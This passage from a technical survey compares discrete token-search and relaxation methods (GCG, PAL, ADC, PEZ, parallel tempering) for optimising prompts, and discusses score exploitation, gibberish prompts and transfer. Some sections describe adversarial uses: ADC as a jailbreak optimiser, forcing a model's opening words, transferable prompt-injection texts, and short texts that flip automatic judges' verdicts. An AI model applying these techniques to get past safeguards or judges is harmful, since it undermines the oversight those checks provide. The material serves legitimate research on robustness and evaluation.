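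*Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compares annealing with other general-purpose methods for writing prompts. The searches delete, add, swap or paraphrase whole phrases. Tabu search does not return to recently visited prompts. The genetic algorithm joins the beginning of one prompt to the end of another, and harmony search builds new prompts from segments of several stored ones. The figures are average accuracies on eight tasks that each have two possible answers, with time limited for one model and the number of calls limited for the other.

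| Search | GPT-2 Large, 45 minutes | GPT-3 Babbage, 8,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| Annealing | 53.9% | 56.9% |
| Tabu search | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| Harmony search | 55.0% | 59.8% |

Annealing did no better than hill climbing on GPT-2. Its lead on GPT-3 was about the same size as the standard deviation between its own runs, 1.6 points. Annealing is guaranteed in theory to find the best reachable text if the temperature falls slowly enough, but only with unlimited time. Harmony search had the clearest advantage, probably because it can move a whole useful phrase from one prompt to another. A search over single tokens has fewer such phrases to reuse.

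### Several temperatures at once

Annealing requires a schedule for lowering the temperature, and a search that cools too soon gets stuck. Parallel tempering avoids the schedule by running several copies of the search at different fixed temperatures. The hot copies explore, and copies with neighbouring temperatures occasionally exchange texts. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses this method to improve written prompts. Its score is the log-probability of the right answers to a few examples plus the log-probability of the prompt itself, which favours fluent wording.

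Each copy goes through the positions in random order. At each one it draws a single replacement b for the current token a, with a probability proportional to

exp(½ (e_b − e_a) · g − d(a, b)/2α).

The first term is half the usual gradient estimate of the gain. The second, in which d measures the distance between the two embeddings, makes distant tokens less likely to be proposed. This should help because the estimate is least reliable for them. The program then computes the exact score and accepts or rejects the swap using a rule like the one for annealing, with a correction for how often it would propose the reverse swap. Zhou and Ou changed one position at a time because proposals that changed every position at once were often rejected.

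A proposed exchange always happens if the hotter copy's text has the higher score. Otherwise its probability is exp(−(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)Δ), where T₁ is the lower temperature, T₂ is the higher one, and Δ is how much lower the hotter copy's text scores. With temperatures of 1 and 2, a text that scores 4 points lower moves to the cooler copy 14% of the time.

Zhou and Ou tested the method on a local optimum for which they knew a better solution. They gave a model a heading that introduced two lines of Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought", followed by the poem's fourth and last line, and left six tokens free in between. The search started from the poem's first line, which came from the model. The third line scores higher because it leads into the fourth. A single copy of the search never left the first line, but nine copies at temperatures from 1 to 2 found the third. The nine copies did about nine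 times as much work per round, and Zhou and Ou don't report nine separate searches at a temperature of 1. The experiment therefore shows that the method can escape a local optimum, but not that it needs less computation than restarts to do so.

They then started from prompts that a language model had written for 24 small tasks, such as finding the second letter of a word. Average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, with gains on 13 tasks, losses on nine and no change on two. Accuracy on the second-letter task rose from 10% to 63% because the original prompt had described the wrong letter. The average gain on the other 23 tasks was one percentage point.

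Some of the failures came from the score rather than the search. On a task that involved picking the animals out of a list, the search cut the loss from 324 to 147, but accuracy on new examples fell from 81% to 49%. The score used only six examples, and a more thorough search can fit their accidental features better.

The method also needs computation equivalent to about 640,000 forward passes per example, 2.5 times as much as a 500-step GCG run. Eight copies, 1,000 rounds and 20 positions make 160,000 proposals, each of which needs a gradient and an exact check. Gradients take up three quarters of this computation because the program computes a new one for every candidate it checks.

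### Leaving out the gradient

A search that draws replacements at random can try tokens that the gradient always ranks too low, and it works without access to the model's weights. Skipping the gradient saves under 1% of the computation in a GCG step, so random search needs some other advantage to offset its worse candidates.

QCG, one of the gradient-free methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit, keeps a pool of the 128 best texts it has found. At each step it makes 1,024 random single-token swaps and scores the results. RAL keeps one text but moves to a new one after only 32 checks.

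### Relaxing the choice of tokens

Continuous relaxations can adjust every position at every step, so they don't have to find a useful combination one swap at a time. They also use little computation per step. Akar's search for free vectors that make a model answer in German took 150 steps, which together used less computation than one GCG step with 512 checks. Converting the result back to tokens is difficult, and three methods handle this in different ways.

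PEZ, by Wen and colleagues, keeps a free vector v for each position but computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens:

v ← v + η ∇F(round(v)),

where η is the step size. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings at 0 and 1, the gradient at 0 is 2 and η is 0.1. The vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token changes to the one at 1. A program that stored only the rounded vector would go back to 0 after every step. PEZ can therefore accumulate small moves until they add up to a swap.

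The swap happens whether or not it raises the score. If the gradient at 1 is −2, the vector returns to 0.4 and keeps switching between the two tokens. Several positions can also switch in the same step, with a combined effect that the separate gradients don't predict. But each step computes the exact score of a real text, so the program can keep the best text it has found, as Williams and colleagues did. When an application has many examples, PEZ computes the gradient on a new batch at each step, as *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

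GBDA comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). It searches for a probability distribution over texts, with a weight θ for every token at every position. To compute a gradient, the program adds random noise ε to the weights and turns the result into a mixture in which token k has the share

z_k = exp((θ_k + ε_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + εⱼ)/τ).

A low τ makes each mixture almost entirely one token, and a high τ makes it smoother. At the end, the program draws real texts from the distribution and keeps the best. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, it has a million weights to adjust. The paper calls this excessive, since most successful texts in its robustness tests differ from the original in only a few tokens.

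ADC also starts from mixtures, but it removes tokens from them as the search succeeds. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, observed that the loss rises sharply when a program rounds a broad mixture to one token. After every gradient step, ADC therefore keeps only the S largest entries at each position, sets the rest to zero and rescales the mixture to add up to 1. The number S depends on how many tokens of the target output the model still gets wrong:

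S = exp(number of wrong tokens).

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. It falls to 20 with three wrong tokens and 2.7 with one. With none, S is 1, so every position holds a single token. When S is not a whole number, the program uses different limits at different positions. For example, if S is 2.7 and there are 20 positions, it keeps three tokens at 14 positions and two at the other six.

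ADC can bring back a token it has removed, because Hu and colleagues adjust the shares directly instead of computing them from weights with a softmax, the kind of formula GBDA uses. Under a softmax, the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to its share, so if that share is almost zero, it hardly changes again. Hu and colleagues also use a large step size and strong momentum to carry the search past poor optima. SODA, a method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) for recovering the exact text that a model received, does use a softmax, but it begins with equal shares for all tokens, so no token starts at a disadvantage.

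Each ADC step needs two forward passes and one backward pass, because the program also scores the rounded text. Hu and colleagues run 16 starts side by side for up to 5,000 steps. Counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass, they put the total computation at 93% of a 500-step GCG run. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, ADC uses 24% more than GCG.

Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) combine greedy steps with relaxation in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, adding greedy choices to a search over prompt distributions. They argue that a purely greedy search makes too little use of earlier gradients, and that rounding makes continuous methods unstable.

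### An early comparison, with synonyms

For several years it was hard to tell which search was best, because papers that introduced a new search often changed the permitted replacements too. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by running different searches over the same sets of synonyms. The fastest methods rank the words of a text once by importance, then give each word its best replacement in that order, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy search reconsiders every word after each change, so its checks grow with the square of the length.

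They also tested two methods that keep 60 texts. A genetic algorithm changes a random word in each text and then combines pairs of texts. Particle swarm optimisation also copies words into each text from its own best earlier version and from the best text found so far. These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews with the strictest synonyms.

| Search | Labels changed | Average exact checks |
|---|---|---|
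| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 55 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The genetic algorithm made six times as many checks as greedy search and changed fewer labels. Particle swarm optimisation was the most successful here, but across most of the comparisons its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average than that of a beam of eight, and it needed about six times as many checks.

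The best method depended on how many checks were allowed. On both sets of reviews, the methods that rank words once led after a few checks, but greedy and beam search later overtook them. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking words when time is short or the texts are long. Their results don't apply directly to free tokens, because a program can check every synonym of a word but not every token in a vocabulary.

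### Fourteen methods with the same budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif made a similar comparison for token search in June 2026. They tested 14 methods for finding 20 tokens that, when added to an instruction, make a language model begin its answer with given words. The four models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each method ran 45 times on each model, with three random starts for each of 15 instructions. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

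Each method received a rank from 1 to 14, based on the lowest loss it reached, for every combination of model, instruction and start. These ranks were then averaged. A difference in average rank was statistically significant if it was at least 1.48. The table gives the four best average ranks, rounded to the nearest half.

| Method | Source of candidates | Exact checks per step | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
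| PAL | Gradient | 128 | 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | 5 |

PAL and MAC are both variants of GCG, but only PAL beat it significantly. The two relaxations, PEZ and GBDA, ranked near the bottom, as did two beam methods, BEAST and adversarial decoding. HotFlip, which makes no exact checks, was significantly worse than every other method.

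Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's smaller samples with MAC's momentum. Among 15 methods, the combination had the best average rank (3.26, against 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC), but the three were statistically tied.

Average ranks don't show the size of the differences. A method that always comes second narrowly gets the same rank as one that always comes second by a wide margin. However, when the models wrote their own answers, the methods that ranked better on loss also produced answers that overlapped more with the intended words, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

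Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the ranking of methods after a third or a tenth of the budget was close to the final ranking, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 respectively. At a thirtieth of the budget the correlation was only 0.58, partly because the beam methods ranked higher. These methods reached a low loss quickly and then levelled off. PAL ranked first at every budget.

The beam methods levelled off because they had finished. BEAST keeps 15 texts and tries 15 continuations of each, so 20 tokens take 4,500 checks. For an 8-billion-parameter model and inputs of 100 tokens, that is less than 3% of the budget, so the comparison shows little about what a beam could do with the rest. *Claudini* tested BEAST more fully on the random-string task by running it repeatedly until the budget was used up, and it still ranked 29th out of 33. But BEAST draws its tokens from a language model's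 predictions, which may be especially unhelpful for forcing a random string.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which produce a vector instead of text. The task was to find 30 tokens that, added to a passage, bring its vector close to the average vector of a set of search queries. They used eight topics and three starts per model, and each run had enough computation for about 350 GCG steps. The methods' average ranks correlated at 0.94 with those from the language models. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, but differences below 2.03 were not significant, so the three were statistically tied.

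The two comparisons agree, which suggests that the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on one kind of scorer. It may still depend on each method's settings, which were the same in both comparisons. On the random-string task, automatic tuning lowered GCG's average loss over five models from 4.43 to 3.26, while MAC with its published settings had a loss of 3.85. Tuning then lowered MAC's loss to 2.74, again below GCG's.

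### Why random numbers kept up with the gradient

Surprisingly, RAL roughly matched GCG, although its shortlists are random. Its advantage is that it takes a step after 32 checks instead of GCG's 512, so with the same budget it can take about 16 steps for each GCG step.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common improvements are. Suppose 1% of random swaps raise the score. A batch of 32 then contains an improvement 28% of the time, so 16 batches yield four or five successful moves. GCG makes only one move with the same number of checks, though probably a larger one. Now suppose that only 0.01% of random swaps help, and that helpful swaps are 20 times as common in the gradient shortlist. The 16 random batches together then find an improvement 5% of the time, while a GCG sample of the same total size finds one 64% of the time.

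The benchmark's targets were ordinary opening words, which a language model can produce in response to many different texts, so improvements may have been fairly common. Random strings are much harder to force, and the gradient seems to matter a great deal there. On that task, the four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, about as bad as guessing or worse, compared with 4.43 for GCG. RAL was not among the four, and its small batches might have done better.

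The result implies that a gradient shortlist is a weak guide, because GCG's shortlist gave it no clear advantage over a random shortlist with shorter steps. Improvements in Gemma 2 2B were spread evenly over the ranking, which also suggested this.

The gradient may still be useful. PAL, which uses it, ranked about two places above RAL, more than the 1.48 needed for significance. But PAL also checks 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect. A clean test would run the same program twice with the same number of checks, once with the true gradient and once with random numbers. The tie with GCG means only that no significant difference was found, and a gap of up to about one and a half ranks could have gone unnoticed.

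### Why one relaxation succeeded where others failed

The best programs on the random-string task use a relaxation and build on ADC, which Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark left out. Their success doesn't conflict with the poor results of PEZ and GBDA, two other relaxation methods, in that benchmark. PEZ and GBDA did badly on random strings too, with average losses over five models of 11.21 and 11.01, compared with 4.47 for ADC and 4.43 for GCG.

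The published version of ADC was therefore about as good as GCG on average, but far less consistent. It had the lowest loss of any published method on Gemma-2-2B but did worse than GCG on Qwen2.5-7B. The large gains came from the agents' changes, which lowered the average loss to 1.85. The next table shows the effect of individual changes on Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the strings the agents used to develop their programs.

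| Change to ADC | Further settings tried | Best average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker gradient through some layers | 7 | 0.54 |
| Adding up the losses of parallel runs | 3 | 9.11 |
| Both of these changes | 46 | 0.12 |
| Separate limit on the mixture at each position | 0 | 12.13 |
| Steps that use only the gradient's sign | 0 | 10.65 |

A version of ADC that shrank the mixtures using a separate rule for each position, instead of one shared rule, did no better than guessing. This fits the idea that ADC succeeds because it ties the shrinking to the search's overall progress. PEZ has no mixtures to shrink, and Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GBDA with a fixed τ, so neither method had a similar rule. The evidence is weak because the agents tried only one setting of the separate rule, and others might have worked.

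Good settings for ADC also seem to be model-specific. Settings tuned automatically on Qwen2.5-7B helped on that model but raised ADC's loss from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B and from 2.57 to 5.74 on Llama-3-8B.

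## When a high-scoring text is not a good text

A better search finds texts with higher scores, but the score is often only a proxy for what the user wants. For example, a user might maximise the similarity between a prompt and a picture to find a prompt that reproduces the picture. A learned score is usually a good proxy on texts like those in the scorer's training data. But the search can also select texts unlike the training data, and it does so when the scorer mistakenly gives them higher scores.

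### Why more search can make the result worse

A text's score is F(x) = Q(x) + E(x), where Q is its true quality and E is the scorer's error. An increase in E therefore raises the score as much as an equal increase in Q.

Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary texts whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the top-scoring text typically has a score of about 3.6 and a quality of about 2.9. Now add odd texts that all have a quality of 0, on which the error has a standard deviation of 1. A weak search that tries 100 of them finds one that scores about 2.5, so it still returns the good ordinary text. A thorough search that tries a million finds one that scores about 4.9 and returns it, even though its quality is 0.

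The odd texts get the highest scores because there are so many of them and because the scorer's error on them is larger. Both conditions probably hold in token search. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens are gibberish, and scorers are trained on little gibberish. A better search method can't solve this problem, so the user has to change the scorer or restrict which texts are allowed.

### Image prompts that outscore the original

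Williams and colleagues compared methods for recovering a prompt from an image. They took 100 existing prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each, and used every method to recover a prompt from each image. They generated two new images from each recovered prompt. The search methods maximised the CLIP similarity between prompt and image. Two other methods, BLIP-2 and PRISM, did not use this score. BLIP-2 is an ordinary captioning model. In PRISM, a vision-language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the images it produces.

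All the searches reached a higher CLIP similarity than the captions, but the ranking was different for the regenerated images. FID and KID measure how much one set of images differs from another, so lower scores are better.

| Source of the prompt | FID | KID | Similarity to the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 209.8 | −0.001 | 1 |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 captions | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
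| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

The captions beat PEZ only slightly, with a better FID and about the same KID. GCG was among the best at raising CLIP similarity but did worse than PEZ on the images. PRISM's lead is less surprising, because it judges prompts by the images they generate.

Every search found prompts that scored higher than the originals, which is the clearest sign that the score is faulty. The original prompts are the correct answers by definition, so there is no reason to expect a stronger search for CLIP similarity to end closer to them.

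### The translation model that preferred silence

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a similar fault by eliminating search errors. For each of 2,169 English sentences, they found the German translation to which a model assigned the highest probability. This is possible because the probability of an unfinished translation can only fall as words are added. Once it drops below that of the best complete translation found so far, the program can discard that unfinished translation and everything that begins with it.

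The table gives the results. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty. Every extra token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1. If a good 20-token translation has an average probability of 0.5 per token, its total probability is about one in a million. An empty translation scores higher even if the model gives an immediate end a probability of only one in 100,000. With a beam of ten, this fault usually doesn't show in the output, because ten first tokens are usually more probable than an immediate end and the search discards the empty translation at the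 first step.

Part of this fault appeared when researchers used wider beams. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* reports that BLEU peaked at a width of 10, then fell as the translations became too short. Three other models had the same fault, giving an empty translation the highest score for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers therefore need to evaluate translation models separately from the search.

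Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to correct the score. On about half of the test sentences, they ran exact search with the length fixed at that of the human translation. BLEU was 37.9, compared with 37.0 for a beam of ten. The probabilities therefore ranked translations of equal length well, and exact search did no harm when it compared only those. In practice, nobody knows the right length in advance. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, gave 36.4 with exact search, slightly worse than the plain beam.

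### What the word "nobody" revealed

In a robustness test, the user wants a high-scoring text that makes the model fail. Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. They searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence that would cause errors. One model correctly recognised 89.46% of the pairs in which the second sentence does follow. With "nobody" in front, it labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

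To find out why, they measured how strongly each word in the dataset goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))].

The value is zero if the word and the label are independent, and high if they occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody" had the highest value for the label "contradiction". The model had evidently learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction regardless of the first sentence.

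The word "tv", which also has a high value for contradiction, reduced accuracy on the same pairs to 1.45%. Negation can't explain this effect, though it might explain that of "nobody", which could really reverse a sentence's meaning. Wallace and colleagues found "tv" by counting words, without a search. In reading comprehension, however, combinations of high-value words found by counting worked far less well than the texts from the search.

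The search also showed that the model had not learned to associate entailment with single words, since no word was very successful at turning contradictions into entailments. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the model relies on word overlap between the two sentences to predict entailment, and one fixed word can't increase that overlap for every pair.

### Why the texts look like gibberish

Most scores don't reward grammar, and grammatical texts are a tiny share of all token sequences. *Talking Nonsense* used GCG to find 20-token texts that make chat models reproduce given sentences, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles. These texts were about as improbable as random tokens under Llama-2-7B, with an average negative log-probability of 11.7 per token, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts.

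But the texts were not random. Those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences. When Williams and colleagues gave GCG a picture of a goblin, the prompt it found included "criticalrole", the name of a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons. A search for the highest score will use any association the model has learned, including ones a human writer would be unlikely to think of.

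In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that make Pythia-6.9B write the same continuation as it does after an ordinary piece of Wikipedia text. They then deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Some of the gibberish is therefore padding, because the search has to fill every position even when fewer tokens would do.

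Next they replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common ones. Some tokens were fillers, which could not be removed but could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to change. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, whereas most neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred together in the model's training data.

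The four researchers could partly see this structure. The tokens they marked as important had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But the researchers could also see the continuation, which makes keywords much easier to spot.

### How easily the texts break

In *Talking Nonsense*, removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful texts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing all the punctuation broke 97%. A text counted as broken unless the model still produced the whole target sentence, so a small fall in the score can look like a complete failure.

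These figures agree fairly well with the deletion experiment on Pythia, where about a fifth of all tokens could be removed. If a fifth of the tokens have no effect, deleting one random token from each text should break about 80% of the texts.

*Prompts have evil twins* searched for garbled prompts that make a model answer as it would answer a given natural prompt. Replacing a token with a marker for unknown text generally changed the model's answers more for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones. Natural language repeats information, so a reader can often guess a missing word. A search that scores only the exact text does not select for this redundancy.

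Shuffling the tokens harmed the natural prompts more than the garbled ones on the Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma. On Mistral it harmed the garbled ones more, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference. If a garbled prompt works mainly as a collection of keywords, their order may not matter much.

### Adding fluency to the score

The usual remedy for gibberish is to reward texts that a language model considers probable:

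F_λ(x) = F(x) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The weight λ sets how much score the search gives up for fluency. Dividing by the length n prevents the sum from favouring short texts, as it did in translation. This term allows an improbable token if it raises the score enough, whereas a filter would discard that token whatever its score.

Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts after which Pythia-12B would write "dog", excluding texts that contained the word. They scored each text by the lead of "dog", which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. They list seven texts with different balances of lead and fluency, and the table shows which has the highest combined score at each of four values of λ. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

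| λ | Text | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "canine", then mostly fragments and symbols | 4.62 | 18,840 |
| 0.1 | "canine not running", then mostly symbols | 4.57 | 6,718 |
| 1 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| 10 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces perplexity by a factor of 90 and the lead by 30%. Raising it further to 10 only halves the perplexity but removes 70% of the remaining lead. Ordinary passages of this length have a perplexity of around 40, so even the λ = 10 text is less fluent than most. The right λ also depends on the scale of the score and on the feature, so Thompson and colleagues search with eight values at once.

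Requiring fluency can also remove much of the search's advantage over real text. For random directions in the model's internal state, unrestricted search beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When Thompson and colleagues considered only reasonably fluent results, the ordinary passages scored slightly higher. However, fluent texts from the search still activated the neuron that responds to "for example" more strongly than real passages did.

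Later results on fluency are mixed. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG with a fluency penalty on 50 mostly difficult features to test whether the penalty helps the search avoid poor local optima. They varied its weight, λ, from 0.3 to 9, and higher values led to lower activations. ADAPT's schedule might still help, because it applies most of its penalty late in the run. With λ = 1, three raters found the texts no easier to interpret than those from plain GCG.

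In *Prompts have evil twins*, adding a fluency term made the found prompt a worse match for the original in about 70% of cases. Restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in English text removed the strange characters without significantly worsening the match. This restriction is a simpler option for a user who only needs text that looks less odd.

The picture prompts gave the opposite result. Williams and colleagues ran AutoDAN, a continuation search, with and without a language model's probabilities. The probabilities raised the CLIP similarity it reached and brought its images close to those from captions, whereas without them its images were about as far from the originals as those from random search. This is probably because CLIP learned from readable captions, so fluency kept the search among texts for which the score is reliable. A neuron's activation is itself the quantity of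 interest, so fluency has no such error to correct.

A language model's probability is also a learned score and has its own faults. If λ is very high, the search mainly maximises that probability, and the most probable text can be useless, as the empty translations show.

### When a text works on another model

A text found by search should work on another model if it relies on something both models have learned. Wallace and colleagues found the word "nobody" by searching with two models, and it reduced a third model's accuracy on the same kind of pair from 90.88% to 0.50%. All three models had learned from the same biased dataset.

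Prompts for retrieving facts transferred less well between models. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts on one model and tried them on others. The table shows accuracy for prompts found on the smaller version of BERT.

| Model tested | With BERT's prompts | With its own prompts |
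|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| T5, largest version tested | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 4.7% | 11.4% |

Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would be right 26.9% of the time, so much of the benefit had disappeared on T5.

In another test, BERT generated the candidates and T5 selected among them. Average accuracy over all 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%, although accuracy on BERT fell to 41.1%. Other pairs did worse. When T5 generated the candidates and GPT-2 selected among them, the average was 16.0%, lower than with prompts from either model alone. Prompts from the BERT and T5 pair also contained a larger share of real English words.

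*Prompts have evil twins* reports wider transfer. It took 100 garbled prompts found by searching on Vicuna, tried them on 14 models, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. On each model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts received the top rating. On Claude 3 Haiku, 36 did. But the searches had started from readable prompts written by GPT-4, and many results still contained the important words of the request, so any model that can read badly damaged English could answer them.

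The same paper reports that prompts transfer well from larger to smaller Pythia models but poorly in the other direction. Much of this difference arises because the paper compares the mismatch on the new model with the mismatch on the old one, and small models are generally easier to match. A fairer comparison is with prompts found on the new model itself. Compared with those, prompts from the largest model tested are 35% worse on the smallest, and prompts from the smallest are 44% worse on the largest.

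Transfer between families seems less likely with more recent models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that texts optimised on one Qwen model remained partly effective on other Qwen models but had almost no effect on most models from other developers.

A few tokens can also make a text fit one model too closely. In reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues found that deleting any token made their texts less effective on the model used in the search. On another model, deleting some tokens raised the success rate for "why" questions from 49.7% to 72.9%. They chose which tokens to delete by testing on that second model, so some of the gain comes from further optimisation on it.

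### Checking a text before relying on it

Overfitting to examples is easiest to detect with new ones. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts that each give the right answer half the time, and measures them all on the same 100 questions. The best prompt will score about 69% on those questions, but only about 50% on 100 new ones. Further optimisation can widen the gap. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that texts with worse scores on their own example worked on other inputs 71% of the time, compared with 46% for texts with better scores.

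The new examples should differ from the old ones in the ways that matter for the intended use. For example, new film reviews from the same website can test whether a prompt works on that site's film reviews in general, but not whether it works on restaurant reviews.

A second scorer can reveal that the search has exploited errors in the first, provided the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Two models trained on the same biased dataset would both have given "nobody" a high score. Comparing the found text with texts known to be good also helps. If it scores higher than they do on the first scorer but lower on the second, as the image prompts did, its high score probably comes from an error in the first scorer.

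The program can also use the second scorer to decide when to stop, by recording both scores during the run and keeping the text from before the second score began to fall. But a scorer used to select texts is no longer independent, so the final test needs another one. A search can mislead automatic judges in the same way. *FlipJev* (2026) used search to find one short text for each of nine datasets. Overall, these texts changed a model's verdict on 43% of the documents that the searches had not used.

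Human judgement is slow, but rating a small sample of texts can show what a score measures. Cardoso and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly each text showed the pattern behind a feature. For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Nearly all the texts that activated a feature more strongly than any passage in the reference corpus were easy to interpret, even though the search did not reward readability.
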